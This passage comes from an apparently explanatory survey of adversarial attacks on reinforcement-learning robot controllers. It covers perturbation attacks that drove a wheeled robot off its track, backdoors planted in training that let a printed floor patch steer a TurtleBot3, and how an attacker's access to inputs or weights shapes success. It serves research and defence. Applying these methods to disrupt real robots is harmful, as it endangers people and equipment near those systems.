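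Shi and colleagues first trained an attacker on the negative of the simpler controller's training reward. This attacker made the robot walk badly but didn't make it fall, so they rewarded the attacker for causing a fall instead. Retraining the competition controller on such attacks worked better than retraining had in the two-player games. New attackers with errors of up to 5 degrees failed against the retrained controller, both in simulation and on the robot.

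In 2026, the team that developed the demonstration attack also tested it on a real ROSMASTER R2, a small wheeled robot trained by reinforcement learning to drive around an indoor track. An encoder compressed each camera image into 128 numbers, and the policy received these along with the robot's speed and turning rate. The attacker could change each of the 130 numbers by up to 0.1.

The demonstration attack, computed on a surrogate, made the robot leave the track in 17 of 19 runs, after a median of 93 steps. The robot never left the track in 5 runs with random perturbations of the same size or in 20 runs without an attack. Two versions of MAD computed on the same surrogate caused exits in 10 of 25 runs. When the attacker could use the victim's weights, both the demonstration attack and MAD caused exits in all five runs, so access to the weights helped MAD much more than it helped the demonstration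 attack.

This is direct evidence that a test-time attack can defeat a physical robot trained by reinforcement learning, but it comes from one robot, one policy and one track. The attacker also changed the encoder's output directly, which the team describes as a compromised perception system. The team didn't try to fool the camera, and it isn't clear that any real scene would produce the altered output.

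Some attacks do work through a robot's camera, but none of the three papers below shows a printed pattern defeating an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that nobody had tampered with. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), a printed patch on the floor made a real TurtleBot3 turn left, turn right, go straight or stop, as the attacker chose, because the attacker had planted this response during training. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) also triggered harmful behavior in real robots whose training the attacker had corrupted. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), printed patches disrupted real robots as they handled objects, and the attacker did not need to tamper with training. However, those robots ran general manipulation policies, which differ in kind from the agents discussed here.

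### Which findings depend on the attacker's access

The gap between the harm done by aimed and random disturbances is the result that carries over best from Atari and continuous control to these settings. It appeared in the two-player games, on the ANYmal controllers and on the track, although the attackers had very different kinds of control. An agent that copes with ordinary noise can therefore still have serious weaknesses, even if nobody can edit the pixels it sees.

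Tiny perturbations are enough in Atari because the attacker can set each of the 28,224 input values independently. A sumo opponent controls only 24 input values, and only through positions its body can reach. A printed patch covers a small part of the image, and its appearance changes with distance and lighting. With so little control, both attackers need much larger changes, which norm-based certificates don't cover.

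Precise control over a long series of actions also depends heavily on the attacker's access. CopyCAT could make an Atari agent take almost any action by writing to its video input, whereas Gleave and colleagues' attackers only had to make the victim fail. The TurtleBot3 followed four different commands, but only because the attacker had trained it to.

Knowing the victim's weights seems to matter less to an attacker than being able to change the victim's inputs. The opponents in the simulated games and the demonstration attack on the track both succeeded without the weights. But the attacker on the track had to get inside the robot's software, and the opponents needed millions of steps of practice against the victim. A designer can make both attacks harder by securing the path from sensor to network and limiting how often strangers can play against the agent.
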